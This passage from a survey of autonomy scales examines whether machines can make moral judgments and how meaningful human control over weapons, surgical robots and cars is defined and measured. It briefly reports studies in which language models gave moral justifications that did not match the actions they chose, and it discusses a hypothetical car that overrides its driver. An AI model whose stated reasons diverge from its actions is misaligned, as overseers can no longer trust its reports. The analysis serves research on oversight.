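Some medical choices require moral judgment. Suppose a surgeon begins an operation and finds more disease than the scans showed. Removing it would probably prolong the patient's life but leave her with a colostomy, which she has said she dreads. The surgeon has to weigh moral reasons and cannot simply follow a rule that somebody else has set. A robot at the top of the surgical scale would face that choice with no surgeon present. The three classifications do not cover whether a machine could make such a choice, but philosophers have argued about it for years.

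### Where the three texts put judgment

SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" partly because a driving system does not govern itself and partly because people use the word inconsistently. Some reserve it for Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US states have defined it in law as roughly Level 3 and above. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word whether a car needs a driver. SAE prefers "automation", which it defines, following the Oxford English Dictionary, as the use of electronic or mechanical devices to replace human labour. A machine could replace all the human labour of driving without anyone giving it the authority to decide what is right.

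J3016 also leaves decisions about the trip outside the dynamic driving task. A computer may choose the departure times, routes and destinations for a fleet of driverless taxis, but SAE treats those choices as serving purposes that a user, such as the dispatcher, has defined. The dispatcher is therefore the one to decide whether to send a taxi into a flooded district, whatever the taxi's level.

Some choices within the driving task also have a moral side. A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to move closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts risk from one person to another. The system makes that manoeuvre from Level 3 upwards, and J3016 has no term for the moral part of choosing it. At Levels 4 and 5, the system may also delay obeying a person. If a passenger in a fast, tightly spaced convoy asks to take the wheel, the car may first leave the convoy, because people may be unable to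 drive safely so close together. The car's engineers decided that safety should come before the passenger's request.

The US Department of Defense assigns the "appropriate levels of human judgment" to commanders and operators. The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must also take care and obey the law of war. The 2023 directive lists five ethical principles for AI, the first of which requires the department's personnel to exercise judgment and remain responsible. The fifth requires AI to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, which comes closest to requiring moral judgment from a machine. But a missile that aborts when it loses its target does this to some extent without weighing reasons.

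The surgical scale assigns "medical decisions" to the robot at Level 4 but does not mention moral ones. Yang and colleagues write that the physician remains in control to a significant extent through Level 4, while the robot essentially carries out commands and fills in more or less of the detail. They seem to have assumed that the doctor would still make the hard choices. At Level 5 there is no doctor, so the robot would have to deal with the patient who dreads a colostomy unless someone had settled the matter with her beforehand. Yang and colleagues ask whether people should trust such robots if they outperform surgeons, but do not answer.

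### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Philosophers have graded moral capacity separately from autonomy. James Moor of Dartmouth College distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006. He explained them again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007), which defends the study of robot ethics.

| Kind of agent | What makes it one | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anybody intended this | A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
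| Implicit ethical agent | Its designers built ethical considerations, usually safety or security, into fixed responses | A cash machine that pays out the right amount |
| Explicit ethical agent | It picks out ethical information in varied situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict | The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories |
| Full ethical agent | It also has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult |

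Implicit ethical agents include the car that leaves its convoy before returning control to its driver and the ground proximity warning system that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens discussed in 2000.

A machine counts as an ethical impact agent because of its effects, and as one of Moor's other three kinds because of what it can do or what it is, so the four kinds do not form a single scale. In Qatar, for example, robots have replaced enslaved boys as camel jockeys, which is a large moral gain from machines with no moral capacity. Moor allows one machine to be of more than one kind, and says that implicit and explicit agents may differ only in degree. Agents can also be unethical, as when a virus makes a home computer send spam. That computer is an implicit unethical agent, because someone has built the bad behaviour into it.

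None of these definitions includes autonomy. A cash machine pays out money without anyone's approval, yet it needs only fixed responses to do so. Moor reserved the phrase "acting from ethics" for explicit agents, which he thought in 2007 were still in the future. He proposed testing for them by comparing a robot's decisions with those of good human judges and assessing the justifications it gave. A robot might pass in only some areas.

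### Wallach and Allen's two axes

In their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen use a diagram with two separate axes. One is autonomy, or how independently a machine acts. The other is sensitivity to moral considerations, or how well the machine detects the morally relevant features of a situation and takes them into account. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and very little moral sensitivity, while software that advises doctors on medical ethics has the reverse.

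They also named three regions of the diagram. In *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) wrote that a machine has "operational morality" when its designers have made nearly all the moral decisions in advance. This works in closed settings with few options, where designers can foresee what the machine will meet. "Functional morality" requires some moral capacity in the machine itself, because designers cannot foresee everything in an open setting. Full, human-like moral agency lies beyond both. Allen said the boundaries were not meant to be strict.

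Four machines, three of them familiar from earlier sections, show whether the two axes really are independent.

| Machine | Autonomy | Sensitivity to moral considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | High: it drives with nobody ready to take over | Low: it detects people and avoids them, by margins that engineers chose |
| Suturing robot (STAR) | Fairly low: it stitches to a plan that a person has approved | Practically none: it tracks tissue, and knows nothing of what the patient wants |
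| Ship's point-defence gun in automatic mode | High in one respect: it fires without approval | Practically none: it sorts radar tracks into threats and non-threats |
| Language model that only gives advice | Very low: nothing happens until somebody acts on the advice | Considerable: it can describe what matters morally in a case nobody prepared it for |

The taxi has high autonomy and little sensitivity to moral considerations, while the language model has the reverse, so neither quality guarantees the other. If the language model's owner lets it send emails and spend money, its autonomy rises sharply, but it is the same model and no more sensitive to moral considerations. Likewise, a crew that switches the gun from waiting for approval to firing by itself changes the gun's class under the directive without changing what the gun can detect.

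The gun is harder to place on the autonomy axis than it appears in the table. Allen describes growing autonomy as less human oversight, more open surroundings and more options. The gun would rank high on the first measure because nobody approves its shots, but near the bottom on the other two because it works in a small patch of sky and can do little except fire or hold fire. The axis combines these measures in one number, as J3016 does with the driver's role and the range of conditions.

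Rating an adviser near zero on autonomy also assumes that people feel free to reject its advice. *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, an earlier article on machine morality, warns that doctors may hesitate to overrule an ethical adviser if a lawyer could later find the disagreement in the computer's records. The system would then be making the decisions in practice, even though its design had not changed.

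There is a more serious doubt about the adviser's high score for sensitivity. Wallach and Allen, in *Any progress in building moral machines*, discuss an experimental language system that gave moral verdicts. Users found that simple keywords could trigger mistakes, and its makers added disclaimers that visitors had to accept before using it. A system can discuss moral considerations fluently and still respond to the wrong features of a case. The two axes can still be independent, but a machine's position on the second is much harder to find than its position on the first.

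### Why a machine might never judge

Some philosophers think that no machine could get far along the second axis. *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, 2015) offers two arguments against autonomous weapons that are meant to hold however good the technology becomes. The objection that sensors confuse civilians with soldiers, by contrast, would no longer apply once engineers built better sensors.

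John Danaher, a philosopher who writes about law and technology, sets out the first in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgment only if moral judgment is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgment is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, a weapon cannot exercise moral judgment.

The first premise rests on the idea that programmers build machines out of explicit instructions. Purves and colleagues support the second with John McDowell's 1979 argument that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will eventually seem wrong in some case. They also cite Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that people judge case by case without general principles.

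The second premise can be true even if particularism is false. Philosophers who firmly believed in principles, such as John Stuart Mill, also thought that people need judgment to apply them. For example, a rule may forbid attacking soldiers who are surrendering, but a man waving a white cloth may be giving up or signalling to his own artillery. Another rule about white cloths would raise the same difficulty in the next unusual case.

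The second argument, from Purves and colleagues, is that even a machine that always did what good judgment requires would not act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of the invaders' ethnic group. He obeys every law of war and attacks only legitimate targets. Most people still feel that something is wrong with what he does, and would object to an army that recruited such men on purpose. People feel similar unease about a soldier who cannot appreciate moral reasons at all, as psychologists believe is true of some psychopaths. Purves and colleagues think a machine resembles this second soldier because it cannot treat anything as a reason.

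They do not conclude that autonomous weapons are always wrong, because a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh the lack of right reasons. They accept the odd consequence that their objection would apply to a mine that could recognise and spare civilians but not to an ordinary mine, since only the first selects whom to kill. They add that sparing civilians would still be an improvement in itself. Their objection thus applies to the selection of targets, the function that the directive uses to define an autonomous weapon.

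### What would follow for the levels

If these arguments are sound, no level on any of the scales, however high, includes moral judgment. At level 10 of the 1978 scale the computer decides everything, but none of its decisions would be moral judgments. Moving a machine up a scale would remove a person's moral judgment from the moment of action, and no other moral judgment would replace it. The only moral judgment left would be what people exercised earlier, when they designed, tested and deployed the machine.

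If machines cannot make moral judgments, the top classes in the three fields would be affected differently. The Pentagon's autonomous class would not change, because a machine can select a target by matching a radar signal, and some weapons already do. Level 5 in J3016 would probably also remain possible. It requires a car to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could, and much of good driving consists of habits and rules that engineers can specify. Some doubt remains about cases such as choosing between hitting a cyclist and swerving into oncoming traffic. The "robotic surgeon" at Level 5 would be affected most. If this level means a robot capable of everything a general surgeon does, and surgeons sometimes have to exercise moral judgment, then no robot could reach it. A narrower Level 5 would still be possible for a robot that performs one kind of operation on patients whose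 wishes a doctor has already discussed with them.

### Machines that learn from cases

The premise that machines need a code is much less plausible now than when it was proposed. Danaher objected at the time that a programmer can give a machine a method for learning from examples instead of a list of principles. The machine then develops its own way of sorting cases, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. He also mentioned copying a human brain in a computer, which remains much more speculative.

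Dancy had made a similar suggestion before the 2015 paper, in a published exchange with Allen (2011), in *The Future of Moral Machines*. Although he is one of the philosophers most closely associated with the second premise, he did not accept the first. He wrote that it is a mistake to demand that a machine follow moral principles, because people need judgment too. For example, no general criteria determine whether someone has been negligent, yet people who understand the concept can tell from case to case, and American courts leave the matter to juries. He thought that connectionist machines (those based on artificial neural networks) might learn from past cases much as children do. Engineers might even copy the finished skill from one machine to another, whereas every child has to learn it from the beginning.

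Allen replied that the two of them held fairly similar views. He regarded principles such as maximising welfare as rules of thumb, which point to features that mattered before and may matter again. Moor answered that if people make good moral decisions without an algorithm that covers every case, they must do it somehow, and a robot might use a similar procedure.

Much of this dispute depends on what "codifiable" means. McDowell argued that nobody can state morality as a set of rules that a person could apply mechanically. A trained network's numbers are in a sense a code, but they are nothing like the list of principles he had in mind, so a network might track moral distinctions even if he is right. The first argument depends on the stronger claim that no computation could track them, and there is little evidence for that.

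If moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules, that may still limit what machines can do. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, Graff (2024) concludes that such agents are unlikely to have full moral competence but may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity to the particular case matters less. This position is more modest than the 2015 one and fits better with machines that learn.

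### Whether good conduct is enough

The argument about right reasons applies however engineers build the machine, even if it learns from cases. Critics mostly reply that reasons matter less than results.

Danaher compares a soldier who has sound moral judgment but picks a morally inappropriate target 20% of the time with a weapon that does not act for moral reasons but picks one only 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would strike 15 more wrong targets than the weapon. It seems hard to justify this to the additional victims by saying that the soldier meant well. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* requires a robot to do better than the average soldier, not to be perfect. It takes this standard from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who relied on a US Army medical survey from the Iraq War in which troops reported having committed or witnessed war crimes, or not knowing what counted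 as one.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, objects to Purves and colleagues that real soldiers do not always act for ideal reasons, so an army that rejects autonomous weapons may get a frightened or vengeful soldier instead of the conscientious one in their argument. Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour might express its commanders' reasons for deploying it, and finds no reason there to prefer soldiers. The idea that a machine can be answerable to other people's reasons has since become central to theories of human control. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, also rejects Purves and colleagues' argument as unsound.

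Purves and colleagues can accept most of this, since they allow better results to outweigh a machine's lack of reasons. They distinguish empirical mistakes, such as a soldier taking a farmer for a fighter, from practical mistakes, such as firing too late, and moral mistakes, such as misjudging what is right given the facts. They concede that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. In Danaher's example, the soldier's errors come from slowness and poor information, so the machine's lower error rate is not evidence that it understands anything about morality.

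Results may well matter most for weapons policy, but good results don't show that a level of autonomy includes moral judgment. They only give people a reason to accept a high level without it. For example, a ship's gun whose software filters out anything that flies like an airliner will spare airliners very reliably, but the people who wrote the filter made the moral judgment.

### Whether moral choices come with the higher levels

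Other writers think that highly autonomous systems cannot avoid making moral choices in practice. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, observe that many of the decisions people hand to robots are morally important, including how to distribute benefits and burdens. Weapons that select targets and software that selects treatments both determine who is harmed.

In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach explains why this becomes more pressing as machines leave controlled settings. Designers can program suitable responses to every situation they foresee, but a machine that meets unforeseen ones needs some way of evaluating its options. He thinks this holds even if machines lack consciousness or free will and so are not true moral agents. In his view, engineers must either build in some sensitivity to moral considerations or stop extending such machines to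 more activities. In a later talk, Wallach described a robot that brings medicine to housebound people. Sooner or later someone will refuse a dose, and the robot might then leave, try persuasion or call a nurse. Each option gives a different weight to the patient's health and her freedom to refuse.

Amitai and Oren Etzioni disagree. In *Incorporating ethics into artificial intelligence* they argue that driverless cars have no moral agency, that calling them "autonomous" is misleading, and that there is little need to teach machines ethics. They think people can deal with much of the problem through the kinds of ethical choice they have made for millennia. They also consider it a grave error to reason from extreme and improbable scenarios. The refused medicine is neither extreme nor improbable, but a care home could settle it with a rule, such as calling a nurse after a second refusal. Whether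 such rules are enough depends on how many of these situations there are and how well people have anticipated them.

Part of the disagreement is about words. A machine's choice can have moral consequences even if the machine does not weigh moral reasons. For example, a loitering munition that hunts for radars might find one beside a hospital. If nobody has given it a way to detect hospitals, it will attack and endanger the patients, although no one has decided that destroying the radar is worth that risk. Higher autonomy increases the number of moral questions that machines settle by default in this way. This does not mean that the machines exercise moral judgment, or that they would need to if people had considered the hospital first.

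Wallach offers a choice between building moral evaluation into machines and holding them back, but a third option is to narrow the setting in which they operate. A driverless taxi stays within its service area, the directive limits a weapon's engagements in time and space, and the prescribing software in Utah can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. These limits let designers foresee more of the situations the machine will meet, so what Wallach and Allen call operational morality can be enough. It may stop being enough if someone widens the setting without changing the machine. The limits also help explain how engineers could build useful scales of autonomy that leave out moral capacity.

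### Tests on language models

A scale of moral capacity would need a way of measuring it, and recent tests of language models show how difficult that is. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) assessed thirteen models using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of human moral development, which run from avoiding punishment at Stage 1 to universal principles at Stage 6. The models overwhelmingly produced the language of Stages 5 and 6, regardless of their size or the prompt. People show roughly the opposite pattern. Some models also gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose.

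The stages are an ordinal scale, but they cannot rank models when nearly every model scores at the top. The paper concludes that a model's stage is not a reliable sign of real moral reasoning. It proposes dilemmas in which the high-minded answer conflicts with the correct action, to see which one a model follows. Because a model's justifications can differ from its actions, its performance as an adviser may not predict how it would behave as an agent.

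Kilov and colleagues looked more directly at what Wallach and Allen call sensitivity. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), models generally reasoned better than people without expert training when given the short, tidy cases that researchers usually use. But these cases leave out most irrelevant detail, so the hardest part of the task is already done. Kilov and colleagues concluded that such tests may greatly overestimate moral ability, because the model does not have to pick out what matters from many irrelevant details. A robot in a hospital ward or a drone over a town would have to do this.

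Later work is more favourable to the models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that earlier researchers' questions did not draw out everything the models could offer. When models and people both wrote marking guides for analysing moral cases, the models' guides covered 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones. This supports placing the advisory model high on the sensitivity axis, at least for cases presented in writing. It is also evidence against the premise that a machine needs a complete list of principles before it can pick out what matters.

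Purves and colleagues could reply that recognising a consideration is different from being moved by it. Researchers now face the problem of measuring this difference. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew the same year between moral performance, giving acceptable answers, and moral competence, giving them for morally appropriate reasons. A test of answers alone cannot rule out a facsimile, a model that imitates moral reasoning without stable commitments. Testers can check whether a verdict holds when they vary the wording of a case or add details that should make no difference. A verdict that holds is evidence of stability, but a consistent imitation would also pass. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if competence also requires responsibility and concern for others, current models do not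 have it.

A machine's ability to recognise moral considerations can therefore be roughly graded, but there is no accepted test of its capacity to act for moral reasons. A grade for recognition would have to be tied to a particular kind of situation, much as a driving level means little without its operational design domain. Good results on consent to surgery would be weak evidence that a machine could judge whether an attack on a radar justified the danger to a hospital. A good grade also would not settle how much autonomy the machine should have. Moor points out that even if a robot were perfectly competent to decide what a woman should eat for her next meal, she could justifiably want to decide for herself.

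## Human control as a measure shared by weapons, surgery and cars

Moor's example of the woman and her meal shows that being able to decide well is different from being entitled to decide. Campaigners against autonomous weapons draw a similar distinction for decisions to kill. Since 2013 they have asked how much control people must keep over a weapon, rather than how much autonomy the weapon may have. They call this requirement "meaningful human control", which means that people and their reasons determine what a system does, and that someone can be held responsible for it. Researchers have since applied the idea to surgical robots and cars, so the same standard can be applied in three fields that classify machines differently.

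### Why control had to be "meaningful"

An early statement of the requirement for meaningful human control is *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had told Parliament that people would always control its weapons. Yet a 2011 note on military doctrine called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the targets it found without asking anyone, and said this could be entirely legal. Both statements could be true if "control" were defined loosely enough. Article 36 pointed out that every weapon is under human control in a loose sense, because somebody always sets some limits on its mission. The word "meaningful" excludes control that consists only of setting such limits.

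Article 36 listed three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan an attack need adequate information about the target area, the weapon's effects and why anything has been suggested as a target. A person has to start the attack by a positive action. Those responsible must be accountable for the outcome. These requirements apply to each individual attack, because control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate thought.

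Under the law of war, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and commanders have no formula for deciding what is excessive. Article 36 therefore includes "deliberative moral reasoning by human beings" in its description of control. This reserves for people the judgment that Purves and colleagues believe machines lack, but it does not depend on their argument. Article 36 also holds that the law gets its force from people who choose to obey it when they could do otherwise, and it doubts that anyone would want to deploy machines that were free to make that choice.

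A second paper from the same year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), shows why proponents of this measure graded the person's role rather than the machine's. Having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee control, for example if that person only presses a button whenever a light comes on. Armies also already use weapons that find their own targets, and a commander's control over these can vary. A sensor-fused artillery shell searches a set area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and attacks the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. If the area is small and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there. An equally autonomous shell that searched a larger area for longer would leave the commander with much less control.

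### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of experts, turned the idea into a scale that runs from the most human control to the least. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), he adapted it from research on how people supervise machines, the field in which Sheridan and Verplank worked.

| Level | What the program does | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
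|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects nothing | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Provides a list of targets | Chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Selects a target | Has a limited time to veto the attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Selects a target and attacks | Takes no part | Unacceptable |

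The verdicts are based on the psychological distinction between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, accept suggestions and overlook missing evidence. For example, they may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf hunting his goats.

At Level 1, the commander knows the target area at the time of the attack, can notice any changes since the attack was planned, and has time to think and a way to abort. Level 2 can preserve these conditions, but a rushed or distracted operator may miss that a target on the list is illegitimate. A ranked list is worse, since people are tempted to accept whatever is at the top.

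Level 3 requires a person to approve an attack, but Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer and not look for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them were significantly less accurate. Level 4 adds time pressure, and the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, which reverses the legal presumption in favour of protecting civilians. Sharkey's example is the Patriot missile system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq War. Level 5 involves no human deliberation.

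The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classes a weapon that waits for approval of every engagement as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, but at Level 3 such a weapon fails Sharkey's test. His evidence better supports a warning about these weapons than a firm boundary between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 list with one target on it is hardly different from a single Level 3 recommendation, and automation bias affects both, so an operator with ten minutes and good pictures at Level 3 may deliberate more than one with ten seconds at Level 2.

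The verdicts also do not depend on the setting. They would rule out a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles unless the crew stop it, even if there is no time to approve each shot. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) instead propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and how the weapon does its task, and the "then" part would state which of five levels, slightly modified from Sharkey's, the law should require. Such a rule could permit Level 4 for a ship's gun in open sea and require Level 1 near a town.

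### Tracking and tracing

Sharkey's scale assumes that control happens around the time of the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, dropped that assumption in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. According to this theory, a responsible person acts from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a good reason to go outside and help a stranger, yet be unable to act on it. Someone under hypnosis may respond to reasons, but the reasons are the hypnotist's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two requirements into conditions for controlling a machine.

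The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would change accordingly if either were different. A system can perform well without meeting this condition. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but only because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognised enemy tanks by an accidental feature would not be tracking its commander's reasons, however well it had done in tests. Purves and colleagues would require the machine itself to act for the right reasons, but tracking requires only that it respond to people's reasons.

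The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. The name comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

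The same person has to understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

### A supervised car and an unsupervised shuttle

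In 2016 a Tesla in "Autopilot" mode failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road and drove into it, killing the Tesla's driver. The system was Level 2 under J3016, so the driver was supposed to be watching throughout. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, accept that the car was under human control in a limited sense, since it would have slowed down if the driver had braked. But it did not respond to his wish to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry, or react to his inattention by slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane.

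Tracing was also doubtful. The manufacturer knew the technical limits but left responsibility with the driver. The driver may not have understood those limits, or how badly people supervise a machine that usually works, and the name "Autopilot" probably added to the misunderstanding. Human control over the car was poor even though its level of autonomy was low.

An airport shuttle on an enclosed track is Level 4 and has nobody ready to take over, but it can satisfy both conditions. The people who run it want it to stop at stations, keep its distance from the next shuttle and stay still while the doors are open. Few other considerations arise on the track, so fairly simple machinery can respond to nearly all of them. Tracing holds if an engineer at the operating company knows what the shuttle cannot do and accepts that people will rightly blame her if it hurts someone.

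In this case, control depends largely on the track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same point about driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. They say a separate lane could keep these cars under control without any change to the software. They also do not rule out that a highly autonomous weapon could meet both conditions in the right kind of operation. In 2018, however, they thought that robots that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured setting could not yet meet them.

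### What a surgeon must do at each level

Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, used the six surgical autonomy levels from 2017 to determine surgeons' duties to their patients when a robot does part of the job. They covered only Levels 0 to 3 because they thought the higher levels were too remote to do more than speculate about.

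| Level | What the robot does | What control requires of the surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Scales down hand movements and filters out tremor | Check that the instruments move as intended |
| 1 | Resists or corrects some movements | Judge whether a correction is right, and override it if not |
| 2 | Performs a task by itself | Watch, hands off, and step in promptly |
| 3 | Produces strategies | Understand the reasons behind them, compare them and decide in time |

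As autonomy increases, the human's duties change in kind more than in amount. A surgeon at Level 3 may do little with her hands, but she has to understand why the robot recommends one plan over another, which could be difficult if it learned to plan from data. Ficuciello and colleagues suggest that such robots may need to provide explanations for their recommendations.

Two robots at the same level can also need very different supervision. ROBODOC mills rigid thigh bone to fit an artificial hip, while STAR stitches bowel, which moves with breathing and blood flow. Ficuciello and colleagues place both at Level 2 for carrying out their tasks, but STAR's supervisor has to check more often and judge how well the robot adapts, so training surgeons by level alone would leave some of them poorly prepared.

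Level 3 in surgery resembles the Level 3 that Sharkey rejects for weapons, since in both a person approves what a machine proposes. Ficuciello and colleagues accept it in surgery if the surgeon has enough time and information to make a real judgment. That is often realistic when a surgeon reviews a plan to join two ends of bowel, but much less so when an operator reviews a target that may move within seconds.

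They also accept that human control may have to give way to the patient's interests. If only the best microsurgeons can supervise a robot that joins tiny blood vessels, the robot will not help less experienced surgeons offer the operation. And when an aneurysm bursts, a robot might one day stop the bleeding faster than a surgeon could approve its plan. For such emergencies they propose an extra level between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", at which the robot plans and performs one limited task with no human veto. *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery* (Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini, 2024) returns to the same conflict. Campaigners against autonomous weapons make no equivalent exception, perhaps because the person a weapon attacks does not benefit from its speed.

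### Whose reasons a car should follow

A car has to respond to the reasons of several people at once, and these reasons can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange them by how directly they affect what the car does. Intentions to brake or steer are the most "proximal". Plans, such as getting home safely, are further away, and the laws and values of a society are furthest. The intentions and plans match the division of driving into operational, tactical and strategic effort that J3016 also uses, but J3016 has no category for the laws and values.

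A simple policy would have the car follow the most immediate reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. In one example, Lucy is driving home through fog when her car swerves around a wreck she has not seen. The car overrules her intention to go straight on because that conflicts with her plan to arrive safely. John, in another car, sees the wreck but tries to drive past because he is tired. His car takes control, pulls over and tells him to help, because the law requires it.

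Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes a car respond better to the reasons that matter. Lucy's case supports this conclusion, but John's case shows that it also means accepting that a car can be under human control when legislators control it and its driver does not. They do not recommend the policy in John's case, and say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should follow. But a passenger who hears that a car is "under meaningful human control" would probably not guess that the car might ignore its driver.

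### Attempts to measure control

Critics object that the requirement is too vague to test. Some of the vagueness is in the phrase itself. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted that people had begun dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, the control could be over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. A crew that can switch off a ship's gun controls the system but may not control any particular shot. Roff and Moyes (2021), who support the requirement, list what the control should cover among the points still to negotiate, along with how far engineers can program human control into a machine.

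Tracking and tracing are more precise but still do not specify which reasons are relevant or how reliably a system must respond to them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio reply that a system can meet these conditions to a greater or lesser extent, so designers can use them to compare two designs without agreeing on a minimum standard.

In *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, a Delft doctoral thesis, Suryana (2026) tried to quantify the conditions. Suryana began with expert interviews about the reasons that should guide a car in awkward everyday situations, then expressed such reasons in a form that software can use to score possible paths, for example when a car overtakes a cyclist. The thesis also examined Tesla drivers' experiences and simulator tests. Behavioural data captured some aspects of tracking but could not establish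 tracing by themselves, since tracing concerns what somebody understands, and a driver with both hands on the wheel may still misunderstand the car.

A simulator study, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), compared what drivers did in a partially automated car with how much control they felt they had. The data confirmed only one of the predicted relationships, between opposing forces on the steering wheel and drivers' scores for "perceived AV understanding". Another was significant, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. The researchers had assumed that quick reactions meant more control, but drivers who reported sufficient control tended to react more slowly.

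Those drivers may have felt in control because they had relaxed, which would make the feeling a poor measure of control, or reaction time may be the poor measure. Choosing between these explanations would require an independent measure of how much control the drivers had, which is what the study was meant to provide. The study also relied on a single question about sufficient control, and the drivers had to steer but not manage their speed. Suryana doubts that anyone will ever be able to call a system "fully under meaningful human control".

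### Control without good conduct

Another objection is that the requirement leaves moral decisions to people without determining which decisions are right. In the clearest example, which comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves, a commander uses a weapon to gain an advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the law of war. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control even though the attack is a crime, because it does what she wants for her own bad reasons, and she understands what it will do and that others may blame her.

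They answer that control is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. This is partly fair, since a court would know whom to convict, which it might not if the weapon had acted outside anyone's control. But the case is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a system track the *relevant moral* reasons. If the commander's reasons count, tracking is close to obedience, but if only good reasons count, people must agree on what is right before they can tell whether a system is under control. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the idea to help people put it into practice.

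### The wording in Geneva

Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose delegates received Article 36's second paper in 2013. The draft under discussion by the convention's expert group in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This phrase combines the Pentagon's preferred word, judgment, with the campaigners' word, control. Like "appropriate levels" in Directive 3000.09, "context-appropriate" does not specify how much is needed, though it could allow for rules like those of Amoroso and Tamburrini.

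The convention's members met in Geneva from November 16 to 20, 2026, to consider what *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future agreement. During the meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026), which is broader than control over individual attacks. The 128 member states could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Neither wording has therefore become a treaty obligation.

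## What happened when the scales were applied to real systems

Someone has to decide which level of autonomy each product belongs to, just as someone would have to decide which weapons are covered by any phrase the states in Geneva agree on. People have now tried to classify a fair number of real products. The fullest count is for surgery, where four researchers at Mount Sinai in New York went through the US regulator's files.

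### Forty-nine surgical robots

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) set out to classify every surgical robot that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2023. The team collected 37,981 records from three of the agency's databases. One researcher screened them by hand, removing items such as examination gloves and powered wheelchairs, and the team reviewed 6,445 full documents. Of these, 1,620 concerned surgical robots, but they described only 49 different robots because companies file again whenever they modify a device.

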